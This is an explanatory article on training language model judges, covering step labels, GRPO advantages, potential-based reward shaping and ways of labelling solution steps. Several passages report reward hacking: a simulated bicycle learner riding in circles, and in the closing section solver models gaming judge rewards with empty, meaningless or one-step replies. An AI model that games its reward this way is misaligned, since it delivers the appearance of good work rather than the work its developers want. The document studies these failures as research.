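# Step-wise labels and reward shaping in the training of language model judges

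## Language model judges, step labels and shaped rewards

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates a piece of work, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, a computer program, or a pair of rival answers to a user's question. Its verdict may be a choice between two answers, a score, or just "right" or "wrong". A judge of correctness is also called a verifier. Human graders are slow and expensive, and much of what language models write has no answer key for a program to check against, so developers use other models for much of the grading.

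Language model judges grade outputs on benchmarks and choose which of several sampled answers to show a user. They also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a number for each output and is trained towards outputs that earn high numbers. Mistakes do the most harm in reinforcement learning, because the model will produce more and more of whatever its judge overrates, while a wrong verdict on a benchmark only misplaces one model in a table.

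In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine judges that do well on fixed test sets but fail as a source of reward. They attribute the failure to training judges on the verdict alone. A judge that earns the same credit for every correct verdict, no matter how it reached that verdict, can learn shortcuts that work only on its training data.

Developers have tried to give judges more to learn from by labeling intermediate steps as good or bad, or by adding terms to the reward for a correct verdict. Labels take money or computation to produce. A judge trained with extra reward terms may learn to earn them without judging more accurately, and much of the theory of reward design concerns when that can happen.

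### Forms of judge

The classical form of language model judge is the scalar reward model. Developers replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, with no explanation, and train the model to give better answers higher numbers.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Lightman and colleagues (2023), who found that a model trained on step labels picked the best of several solutions far more reliably than one trained on final answers. Most process reward models have been classifiers too. Some output a "+" or "−" as ordinary text, but this doesn't explain the judgment any more than a number does.

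A generative judge writes out its reasons, called a rationale, before it gives a verdict. This makes its judgements more readable, and it also matters for training because the rationale is sampled text. The same judge will write a different rationale each time, and reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. Xiong and colleagues train a process reward model that is also a generative judge and writes a rationale about every step.

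Judges also differ in how many answers they read at once. A pairwise judge reads two answers and picks the better one, while a pointwise judge reads one answer and scores it. Pairwise judges have position bias, a tendency to change the verdict when the two answers swap places. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) train both kinds in *J1* and call the pointwise judge consistent by design, since it sees only one answer at a time.

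### What an outcome-only reward leaves out

Suppose a shop charges £3 for a pen and takes £4 off any order of more than five. What do eight pens cost? A model answers in three steps:

1. Eight pens at £3 each come to £24.
2. Eight is more than five, so the discount applies.
3. £24 − £4 = £18, so eight pens cost £18.

The right answer is £20, so the reference verdict on this solution is "wrong". An outcome-only reward is 1 if the judge's verdict matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Whitehouse and colleagues use this as their basic reward, and so do Wang and colleagues. Here are four judgments that one judge might produce on the pen problem.

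| Judgment | Rationale | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steps 1 and 2 hold; in step 3, 24 − 4 is 20 | wrong | 1 |
| B | Step 1 fails, because eight pens at £3 come to £26 | wrong | 1 |
| C | Step 2 fails, because the discount needs ten pens | wrong | 1 |
| D | Steps 1 and 2 hold, and so does step 3 | right | 0 |

Only A found the error. B and C reached the correct verdict through mistaken reasoning, which is known as spurious correctness, and received the same reward as A. D checked two steps correctly and made a mistake on the third. It made fewer false claims about the early steps than B or C, but its reward was 0. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information per judgment, however long the rationale is, and that bit does not indicate where the error is or why it is an error.

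Training on many problems should correct some of this, because a judge that invents errors will also reject sound solutions and lose reward for doing so. But the correction is slow, and it depends on the training set containing enough of the sound solutions in which the judge tends to invent errors. If a shortcut agrees with the reference verdicts throughout the training data, training will not correct it.

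### Two places for a step label

A label can apply to a single step of a solution. In the pen problem, steps 1 and 2 get "good" and step 3 gets "bad". The judge then answers three small questions instead of one large one, and the ranking in the table changes because D answers two of the three correctly, while B loses the reward for step 1. Xiong and colleagues train their judge this way. It is given the problem, the solution so far and one new step, writes a rationale, and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on that step matches the label. People can supply such labels by hand, but Xiong and colleagues compute theirs from how often new attempts that continue from a given point in the solution reach the correct answer.

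Step labels divide the work being judged into smaller pieces, but each label is still an outcome for the judge to predict, and the judge's rationale goes unchecked. If step 3 is labelled bad, a judge could mark it as bad because £18 is too round a price and still receive full reward.

A label can assess the judge's reasons only if it applies to a step of the judge's rationale. B's claim that eight pens at £3 come to £26 would then count against it even though its verdict is correct. Such labels are harder to obtain than labels for verdicts. A verdict on a solution to a mathematics problem can usually be checked against a definite answer, but two competent graders may give different reasons for the same verdict, and someone has to decide which reasons count. Wang and colleagues use the reasons that human annotators wrote when comparing two answers. Another language model can also check the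 reasons, but this raises the question of how to check that model's judgements.

A judge can be asked to assess a solution step by step without any labels for the steps. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2025 design by Zha and colleagues in which the judge comments on every step but earns reward only for its verdict on the final answer. The hope is that a judge cannot get final verdicts right without becoming good at judging the steps, but B and C give reason to doubt this.

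Some additions to the reward depend only on the judge's verdict and use no step labels. A developer can increase the reward when the judge picks the same answer in both orders of presentation, or when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. These additions are easy to make because the only reference they need is the correct verdict, which the developer already has.

### GRPO: learning from a group of judgments

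Many of these judges learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve mathematics problems. For each prompt the model samples a group of outputs. Each output gets a reward, and the method converts it into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

An update then makes every token (word fragment) in an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative, in proportion to its size.

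Judgments A to D, taken as one group, have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. A, B and C each get an advantage of +0.58, and D gets −1.73. The judge becomes somewhat more likely to write what A wrote and, to the same degree, to write that eight pens cost £26. It becomes much less likely to write what D wrote, including D's two correct checks. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about solvers in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*: a solution that starts well but contains an error in its last step is penalised on every step, because all its tokens share one advantage.

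The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of increasing advantages in groups where nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation in those groups is small. If only one output succeeds or only one fails, its advantage has a magnitude of 1.73 in a group of four and 7.9 in a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used.

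GRPO can also use step rewards. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a process reward model scores each step of every output, and the method standardises all those scores together. A token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores from its step to the end, so tokens in the same output can have different advantages. In the paper's comparison, on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the step version did better than the outcome version on both benchmarks. However, that model was trained to solve problems, so its steps led towards an answer. Training a judge this way requires something that can score the steps of a rationale.

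Now suppose the judge had given the verdict "wrong" in all four samples. All four rewards are 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. The group produces no update, whatever the rationales contain. The same happens if all four verdicts are incorrect. Judges are prone to this because a verdict often has only two possible values. If a judge is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of problem, four independent samples will all earn the same reward about 66% of the time. At 95% accuracy, this rises to 81%. An outcome-only reward therefore produces fewer updates as the judge becomes more accurate, even if the judge's reasoning is still poor.

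One remedy is to discard such groups and sample more. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this for mathematics problems. Its developers noticed that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, so they dropped prompts whose outputs were all right or all wrong and drew new ones until the batch was full. Adding this step to their other changes raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 42 to 50 points.

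The gain is sometimes smaller. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) describes training a judge of image quality, during which all the rewards were identical in 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%). Resampling removed all of these groups, but it required 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time per epoch. The judge's two average correlation scores each rose by less than 0.01, and the developers went back to plain GRPO because they could not spare the extra time.

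The other remedy is a finer-grained reward. If A's rationale earned 1 and B's earned 0.4, a group of four correct verdicts would still provide a training signal.

### Reward shaping and the bicycle

Reward shaping adds or multiplies in extra reward terms to guide learning towards the main goal. Both the practice and its best-known failure are much older than language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A learner that acts at random almost never reaches a distant goal or receives the reward for doing so, so they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal. Because they did not penalise it for driving away, the program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. On each lap it earned reward while riding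 towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

The program had learned behaviour that earned high reward but was not what its designers wanted. Researchers now call this reward hacking.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates how a learner can exploit a shaping bonus, using a line of states with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives +2 and a step back gives −1. The learner then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. The slides fix the problem by subtracting a further 3 for each step back, so the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

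That cure is an instance of a general theorem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, a policy being a rule for choosing what to do in each state. Their answer starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, for instance an estimate of how near the goal is. For a move from state s to state s′ the extra reward is

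F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Any policy that is best with F added is also best without it, and the other way round. The potential can be a poor guess; a bad Φ may slow learning down, but it does not move the target. The proof turns on one observation. Adding F lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays as it was.

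Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, an extra reward that does not have this form may make a worse policy look best, though not necessarily in every task.

### How the terms cancel

For a language model the state is the prompt together with the text so far. Let a judge write two sentences of rationale and then a verdict, which makes three moves, and let Φ be a guess at the chance that the verdict will be correct. With γ = 1, and with Φ set to 0 once the judgment is finished, a careful judgment and a careless one on the same problem might go like this:

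| Move | Careful: Φ before → after | F | Careless: Φ before → after | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Second sentence | 0.6 → 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.6 → 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Verdict | 0.9 → 0 | −0.9 | 0.2 → 0 | −0.2 |
| Sum | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for both judgments because they start from the same prompt. If the careful judgment earns 1 for its verdict and the careless one earns 0, the shaped totals are 0.5 and −0.5, still exactly 1 apart. With a discount factor below 1, the three terms, each discounted to its own time, add up to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), which is still −Φ(s₀) so long as the final potential Φ(s₃) is zero. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, write out this sum for text generation of any length, where all outputs from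 one prompt receive the same offset.

In episodes that end, the theorem requires the potential Φ to be zero at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on Φ in such episodes, citing a 2017 result by Grześ. A potential that changes during training is a harder case. The same paper cites a proof that the guarantee still holds, while Zhang and colleagues advise freezing the potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if Φ changes along with the policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that the results for changing potentials require a definite structure and do not justify arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

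Shaping of this kind changes when the reward arrives, so the careless judgment loses 0.4 at the sentence where it goes wrong. Plain GRPO cannot use this timing because it assigns a single reward to the whole output. Every output in the group would receive the same −0.5 from shaping, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. So under GRPO with one reward per judgment, a shaping term that meets the theorem's conditions has no effect, and any term that does have an effect is not covered by the theorem's guarantee.

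### What a bonus on the finished judgment pays for

Most shaped rewards for judges are of this unprotected kind. A developer adds a bonus to the finished judgment for well-matched reasons, a stated confidence or a tidy format, and nothing later in the episode cancels it.

A shaping bonus can change which judge scores best. Suppose a correct verdict receives a reward of 1. One judge is correct on 80% of problems and receives a bonus of 0.3 on half of its judgments, while another is correct on 75% and receives the bonus every time. Their average rewards are 0.95 and 1.05, so training favors the less accurate judge. Giving the bonus only when the verdict is correct ensures that wrong verdicts receive no reward, but the less accurate judge can still score higher. If the bonus is independent of correctness, the averages become 0.92 and 0.975.

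A bonus described as potential-based can still change which responses training favours. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a bonus for good reasoning as potential-based, with a potential of zero at the question. For the shaping to cancel, the zero needs to be at the end of the response, as in the table above. Here, the shaping summed over a response equals the bonus on the finished response. This total differs from one response to the next, so training favours whatever the bonus model rates highly. That may well be desirable, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

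A bonus or penalty can change what a model is asked to optimise without being harmful. *DAPO* penalises very long outputs, with the penalty growing from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 20,480. Zhang and colleagues point out that a direct penalty on length changes the objective, but in this case shorter outputs were intended. In *DAPO*'s list of cumulative changes, the score rose from 38 to 41 points when the penalty was added.

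Each bonus needs its own check for the easiest behaviour that earns it. A bonus for every error a judge reports also rewards it for reporting errors that don't exist. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer episodes, and even a one-time bonus can change which course of action earns the most reward. A reward for each sentence of sound reasoning would encourage a judge to pad its reasoning.

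The usual safeguard is to give the auxiliary reward a small weight. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that every auxiliary term needs calibrating and that too large a weight can displace the main objective. Under GRPO, a small weight offers less protection than it seems to. If four judgments all have correct verdicts and one also earns a bonus of 0.05, the rewards are 1.05, 1, 1 and 1. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The bonus is only a twentieth of the reward for a correct verdict, but it moves the judge as strongly as a wrong verdict did in the group with D. Halving the bonus would not change the advantages, because the standard deviation would halve too. For a judge that is right nine times in ten, all four verdicts are correct in about two groups in three.

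## How the steps of a solution get their labels, and how often the labels are wrong

A reward for matching step labels is only as reliable as the labels. Developers can check a finished solution against an answer key, but no key covers the intermediate steps of every solution a model might write, so those steps have to be labeled separately. The first researchers to label steps paid people to do it. Since late 2023, many have used language models instead, which is far cheaper but introduces errors of its own.

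### Labels written by people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step labels with final-answer labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was either false information or a move that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct answer. Every earlier step counted as correct, and every step from the mistake onwards as incorrect. The team discarded about 20% of the data because some annotators disagreed too often with others and some problems were ambiguous. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

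The step labels made little difference to final answers. Each judge scored 96 sampled solutions per problem, and the answer selected was wrong 14.1% of the time after training on step labels and 14.8% after training on final answers. Among the selected solutions with a correct answer, 3.5% and 4.4% respectively contained a wrong step, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The predictions of the judge trained on final answers matched the human step labels better than the final-answer labels it was trained on. This may be because, on simple arithmetic, predicting that a solution will fail is much the same task as detecting its mistake. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

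Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI published far more labels on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They took the problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and used three labels. A step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable in context and contains only computations that a reader can easily verify. It is positive if it also moves the solution forward. Everything else is negative, including a true statement that hides a hard calculation. In the pen problem, "the discount applies" is positive, a reminder that each pen costs £3 is neutral, and "£24 − £4 = £18" is negative.

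For about 95% of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This kept the comparison with final-answer labels simple, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake in a flawed solution. Labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current best judge rated highly, since the judge had missed at least one error in each. As a result, only 14% of the solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct. In small-scale tests, this selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions. Human labels have errors too. To join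 the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

When a judge fine-tuned from GPT-4 on these labels chose among many sampled solutions, it solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, more than a judge trained on final answers or a majority vote over the samples. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained judge scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained judge 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. However, the two judges were trained on different solutions, and the outcome-trained judge on about ten times as many. To compare the two kinds of label on identical solutions, Lightman and colleagues trained small judges with labels from the large judge instead of from humans. The judges trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. They also found that whole-solution labels from the large judge worked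 better than labels based on checking the final answer, because the large judge could reject a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

This is consistent with the near-tie on GSM8K. In the small-scale test, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and larger numbers of step labels did better.

The 78.2% is long out of date. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.1% on MATH for an open 7-billion-parameter model that takes a majority vote over eight samples, without a judge. With that model as the solver, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on PRM800K no longer beat voting. It averaged 64.9% across seven benchmarks, against 66.2% for the vote. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still compare cheaper labels against PRM800K, however.

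### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* replaced the human labeller with a model that finishes the solution. To label a step, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, gave a model the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and sampled N completions, or rollouts. If the rollouts end in answers a₁ to a_N and the correct answer is a\*, the step can receive either of two Monte Carlo labels:

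soft label = (number of rollouts with aⱼ = a\*) ÷ N

hard label = 1 if at least one aⱼ = a\*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model continues the pen problem eight times after step 1. Six rollouts reach £20 and two leave out the discount, so the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Step 3 gives the total as £18. In seven of the eight rollouts after it, the model repeats the £18, and in the other it rechecks the subtraction and gets £20. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is again 1, even though the step is false.

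*Math-Shepherd* used eight rollouts per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and trained its judge on hard labels, mainly for convenience. When the judge picked one of 256 solutions by a 67-billion-parameter model to each MATH problem, 47.0% of its choices were correct, compared with 45.3% for an outcome-trained judge and 45.4% for majority voting. When used as a source of reward, the judge raised a 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome-trained judge.

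They also checked the labels against their own reading of 160 GSM8K steps. With four rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the hard labels were right, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Surprisingly, accuracy fell when they drew more rollouts.

### Correct steps and recoverable steps

A rollout label measures whether a particular model can still reach the right answer from a given step, not whether the step is correct. The two can differ because a weak model can fail after a good step, and a strong one can recover from a bad step. Zhang and colleagues distinguish process reward models, which judge the current step, from value models, which predict future success. Training a process reward model on rollout labels makes it more like a value model.

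How often the hard label goes wrong follows from the success rate of the rollouts. If a correct step leads to the right answer with probability p, all N independent rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the step gets the label "wrong". If the model recovers from a wrong step with probability q, at least one rollout succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and the step gets the label "right". For a correct step on a hard problem with p = 10%, and a wrong step on an easier problem with q = 20%, the chances of a false label are:

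| Rollouts per step | Correct step gets "wrong" | Wrong step gets "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 4 | 66% | 59% |
| 8 | 43% | 83% |
| 16 | 19% | 97% |
| 32 | 3% | 99.9% |

Extra rollouts therefore reduce one error but increase the other, which would explain why accuracy in *Math-Shepherd* fell as N grew. Moving the cut-off does the same. If the hard label required two successes out of eight instead of one, the correct step would get the label "wrong" 81% of the time and the wrong step would get the label "right" 50% of the time. No cut-off can separate these two steps correctly, because the wrong one has the higher success rate.

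Soft labels avoid the cut-off but keep the wrong ordering. They are also imprecise. With eight rollouts and a true success rate of one half, a soft label has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

Label errors also add up over a solution. If each label were right 86% of the time, independently of the others, all the labels in a five-step solution would be right only 47% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on hard problems, so the true figure may be higher. Developers commonly discard everything after the first error, so a correct early step mislabeled "wrong" can make them throw out most of a solution.

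On harder material, the labels are less than 86% accurate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. Using rollouts from seven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it found agreement between 61.0% and 66.5%. Agreement was 63.1% for the largest model, a general model of 32 billion parameters, and 65.5% for the smallest, a mathematics model of 1.5 billion. A stronger model reaches the right answer more often from correct steps, but it also recovers from more wrong ones.

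### Rollout, model-written and human labels compared

Alibaba's Qwen team ran into these difficulties while building its own process reward model. Its first judges, trained on rollout labels for solutions to about 500,000 problems, could not beat majority voting. Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of 7-billion-parameter judge on labels from different sources and tested each one in two ways. In Best-of-8, the judge picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts. In ProcessBench, the judge must find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none, and its score, F1, combines its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

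| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model reading each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Only the two sets of 860,000 can be compared directly, because they cover the same solutions. The judge trained on labels from a model that read each step was 6.4 points better at finding errors than the one trained on labels from rollouts. PRM800K contains different problems and solutions, so its lead can't be attributed to human labelling alone, but it has less than a third as much data.

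The results by difficulty fit the arithmetic above. On GSM8K, the judge trained on Qwen's rollout labels scored 74.0, and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the rollout-trained judge scored only 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the other, and it reported errors in nearly half of the error-free solutions. A judge learns to reject correct steps when its training data marks them as wrong on problems that are too hard for the model doing the rollouts. The *Math-Shepherd* labels led to the opposite problem. The judge trained on them accepted 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors.

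Best-of-8 nearly reverses the order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Checking by hand, they found such solutions among a substantial share of their solver's correct answers, and more often on harder problems. A judge that correctly marks these solutions down scores lower on Best-of-8. Rollout labels are bad at exposing these errors. If a solution recovered from its mistake, a rollout that starts just after the mistake can often recover too, so the wrong step is labeled "right". On the ProcessBench solutions of this type, the judge trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found 3.8% of the errors, and the judge trained on PRM800K found 38.2%.

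The best rule for combining step scores into a score for the whole solution also depended on the source of the labels. Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest worked best for judges trained on human or model-written labels, while using the last step's score alone worked better for those trained on rollouts. This is expected of a value model, because each score predicts the same outcome and the last one is based on the most steps.

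To remedy this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the 72-billion-parameter model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed this filter. A judge trained on them found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the model-written labels. Hard labels were clearly better than soft labels on the 1.5 million samples left after filtering a larger set, but the choice hardly mattered on the 3 million unfiltered samples. When the team had to rely on rollouts alone, the best cut-off was the most lenient one, which counts a step as correct if even one of eight rollouts succeeds.

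The final judges scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The large model scored only 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself, so the filter seems to do more than copy that model's skill into a smaller one. Requiring two flawed methods to agree apparently removed mistakes that each makes alone. With none of this training, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 when prompted, higher than either judge.

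### Repairing rollout labels

Other groups have tried to clean up rollout labels without a much larger model. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) first studied where these labels go wrong. They had four small models use rollouts to label the human-annotated solutions in ProcessBench, and measured how often each model solved each problem from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. When self-confidence was low, the rollouts tended to place the first error too early, because the model failed even from correct steps. When self-confidence was high, they tended to place the first error too late, usually by only a few steps, because the model kept recovering from mistakes until they became too serious.

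Their method divides the soft label by the self-confidence and caps the result at 1. In the example behind the table of false labels, if the model solves the hard problem 10% of the time, the correct step gets 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1. If it solves the easier problem 80% of the time, the wrong step gets 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the correct step now ranks above the wrong one. The method uses these adjusted labels only near the apparent first error, up to two steps before it, where misplacement is most likely. Earlier steps keep their hard labels.

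A correct step whose rollouts all failed has a soft label of zero, which division cannot change. *SCAN* deals with this by running rollouts only on problems that the model usually solves. It also saves work by running them only on solutions with a wrong final answer. Solutions to the same problems with a right answer enter the training data unchecked, with every step labelled correct. Some of them reach the right answer through a wrong step, though Ding and colleagues found this to be rarer on problems where self-confidence is high. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 80 completions, and they put the computation their method needs at 6% of the standard method's.

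A judge trained on 101,000 *SCAN* samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.8 on ProcessBench. A judge trained on 197,000 samples from three models scored 59.1, compared with 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The lead comes from the easier problem sets. The judge trained on the larger *SCAN* dataset scored 12.7 points higher than the PRM800K judge on GSM8K, 4.8 points lower on OlympiadBench and the same on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, it reported errors in 47% of the error-free solutions, compared with 14% for the PRM800K judge.

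Xie and colleagues try to remove false "right" labels. A 7-billion-parameter model checks every rollout that reached the correct answer to see whether a later step explicitly corrects the step under test. If one does, the rollout counts as a failure for the step under test. In the pen problem, the one rollout that rechecked £24 − £4 would no longer count in favour of step 3, so the step would correctly be labelled "wrong". Agreement with human labels rose from 61.0–66.5% to 66.7–69.3%.

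Sound steps mislabelled as wrong need a different method, because a failed rollout contains no sign that the step before it was sound. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a judge on the filtered labels and used it to rescore the training data. Where the judge's score differed from a label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score and started training again. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For judges trained on 128,000 solutions, F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 after filtering and 57.4 after relabelling.

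Relabelling of this sort can entrench a judge's own mistakes. Xie and colleagues argue that the filter leaves so little noise that when the judge strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the judge. This understates the noise, since roughly three in ten labels still disagree with the human ones. The gain on ProcessBench, whose labels come from people, is better evidence that the procedure works, but the judge still rejected 38% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions.

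### Labels without rollouts

Many datasets include a worked solution for each problem, and rollouts use only its last line. In *SPARE* (2025), Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych have a language model compare a new solution with the worked one. In a single pass, the model identifies which worked steps or facts from the question bear on each new step, explains whether the new step is correct, and labels it. A new step may correspond to several worked steps or to none. The method used 2.3 times fewer tokens than labelling by tree search, an elaborate form of rollout labelling.

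Training on step labels improved the judge only modestly. When choosing among 20 solutions per problem from an 8-billion-parameter model, the step-trained judge was right on 20.9% of 500 MATH problems, and an outcome-trained judge was right on 20.2%. A plain majority vote did better than both, at 23.4%. Weighting the votes by a judge's scores raised this to 24.1% with the step-trained judge and 23.8% with the outcome-trained one. These gaps between the two judges amount to only a few answers out of 500. With 256 solutions per problem, the gap widened to 1.2 points.

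Rizvi and colleagues also applied *SPARE* outside mathematics, to questions that require combining several facts and to spatial reasoning, where it beat the outcome-trained judge by 1.5 and 2.0 points. The method depends on good worked solutions, and they tested it only with clean ones. Because the model sees a reference solution, it may label a valid but unfamiliar route as wrong. Lightman and colleagues avoided this risk by hiding reference solutions from their labellers. Rizvi and colleagues try to prevent it by instructing the model to accept alternative paths.

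Another way to get reliable labels is to create the errors on purpose. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification, in which a program checks the logic, to build solutions with a controlled first error, so the error's position is known from the start. It is unclear whether errors created on purpose resemble those that models make unprompted.

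### Training without step labels

Some recent methods use no step labels. The TIPS method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like the design by Zha and colleagues, rewards a judge only for its verdict on the final answer, in the hope that the judge will also get better at checking steps. This relies on wrong steps leading to wrong answers, but Zhang and colleagues found many solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step.

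TIPS still needs correct final answers. The unsupervised process reward model, or uPRM, that Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), describe in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* needs neither answers nor step labels. It starts from the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to the marks "+" and "−" after each step. For every possible position of the first error, the method writes "+" after the earlier steps and "−" after the suspect one, and multiplies the probabilities of those marks. Suppose that in the pen problem a model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.8 after step 2 and 0.4 after step 3:

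| Supposed first error | Marks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 |

The best candidate is an error at step 3, which is correct. (The method adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same order.)

On its own, this only elicits the model's judgment. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on it by scoring about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a judge to choose the error positions that get the highest joint score. This score can be very high if every solution gets the same verdict, such as "no error", because the model continues the pattern. To prevent this, they penalize the judge when more than about three quarters of the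 verdicts in a batch are the same, and add a term to the objective that rewards it for keeping its probabilities spread out.

The judge, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, averaged 48.4 on the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 when the same model assessed each solution separately. The 48.4 is better than the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues got from rollout labels and worse than the 56.5 from human labels, though the underlying models differ. The training solutions came from PRM800K without their labels. Some supervision remained, since Lightman and colleagues had picked most of the solutions using final answers and a judge trained on human labels.

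### Why the unsupervised judge was harder to hack

Gadetsky and colleagues also used their judge, uPRM, as the only source of reward for training solvers. They compared it with a supervised judge that had the same architecture and training solutions but learned from the human labels. The supervised judge was much easier to exploit. With its reward, training collapsed within 50 iterations for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and after several hundred for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. With uPRM, both solvers finished their 532 iterations without visible reward hacking. The smaller solver averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks when trained with uPRM, compared with 43.2% when rewarded for correct final answers and 45.8% when trained with the supervised judge, measured before the collapse.

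uPRM was not immune. A general-purpose solver of 7 billion parameters learned to exploit both judges. Under the supervised judge it was producing empty or meaningless replies by about iteration 30. Under uPRM it held out until about iteration 100, and then wrote one sensible first step and stopped. The reward in these runs was close to the lowest score that any step received, so a solver with fewer steps had fewer chances to be marked down. That may be why both failures ended in very short replies.

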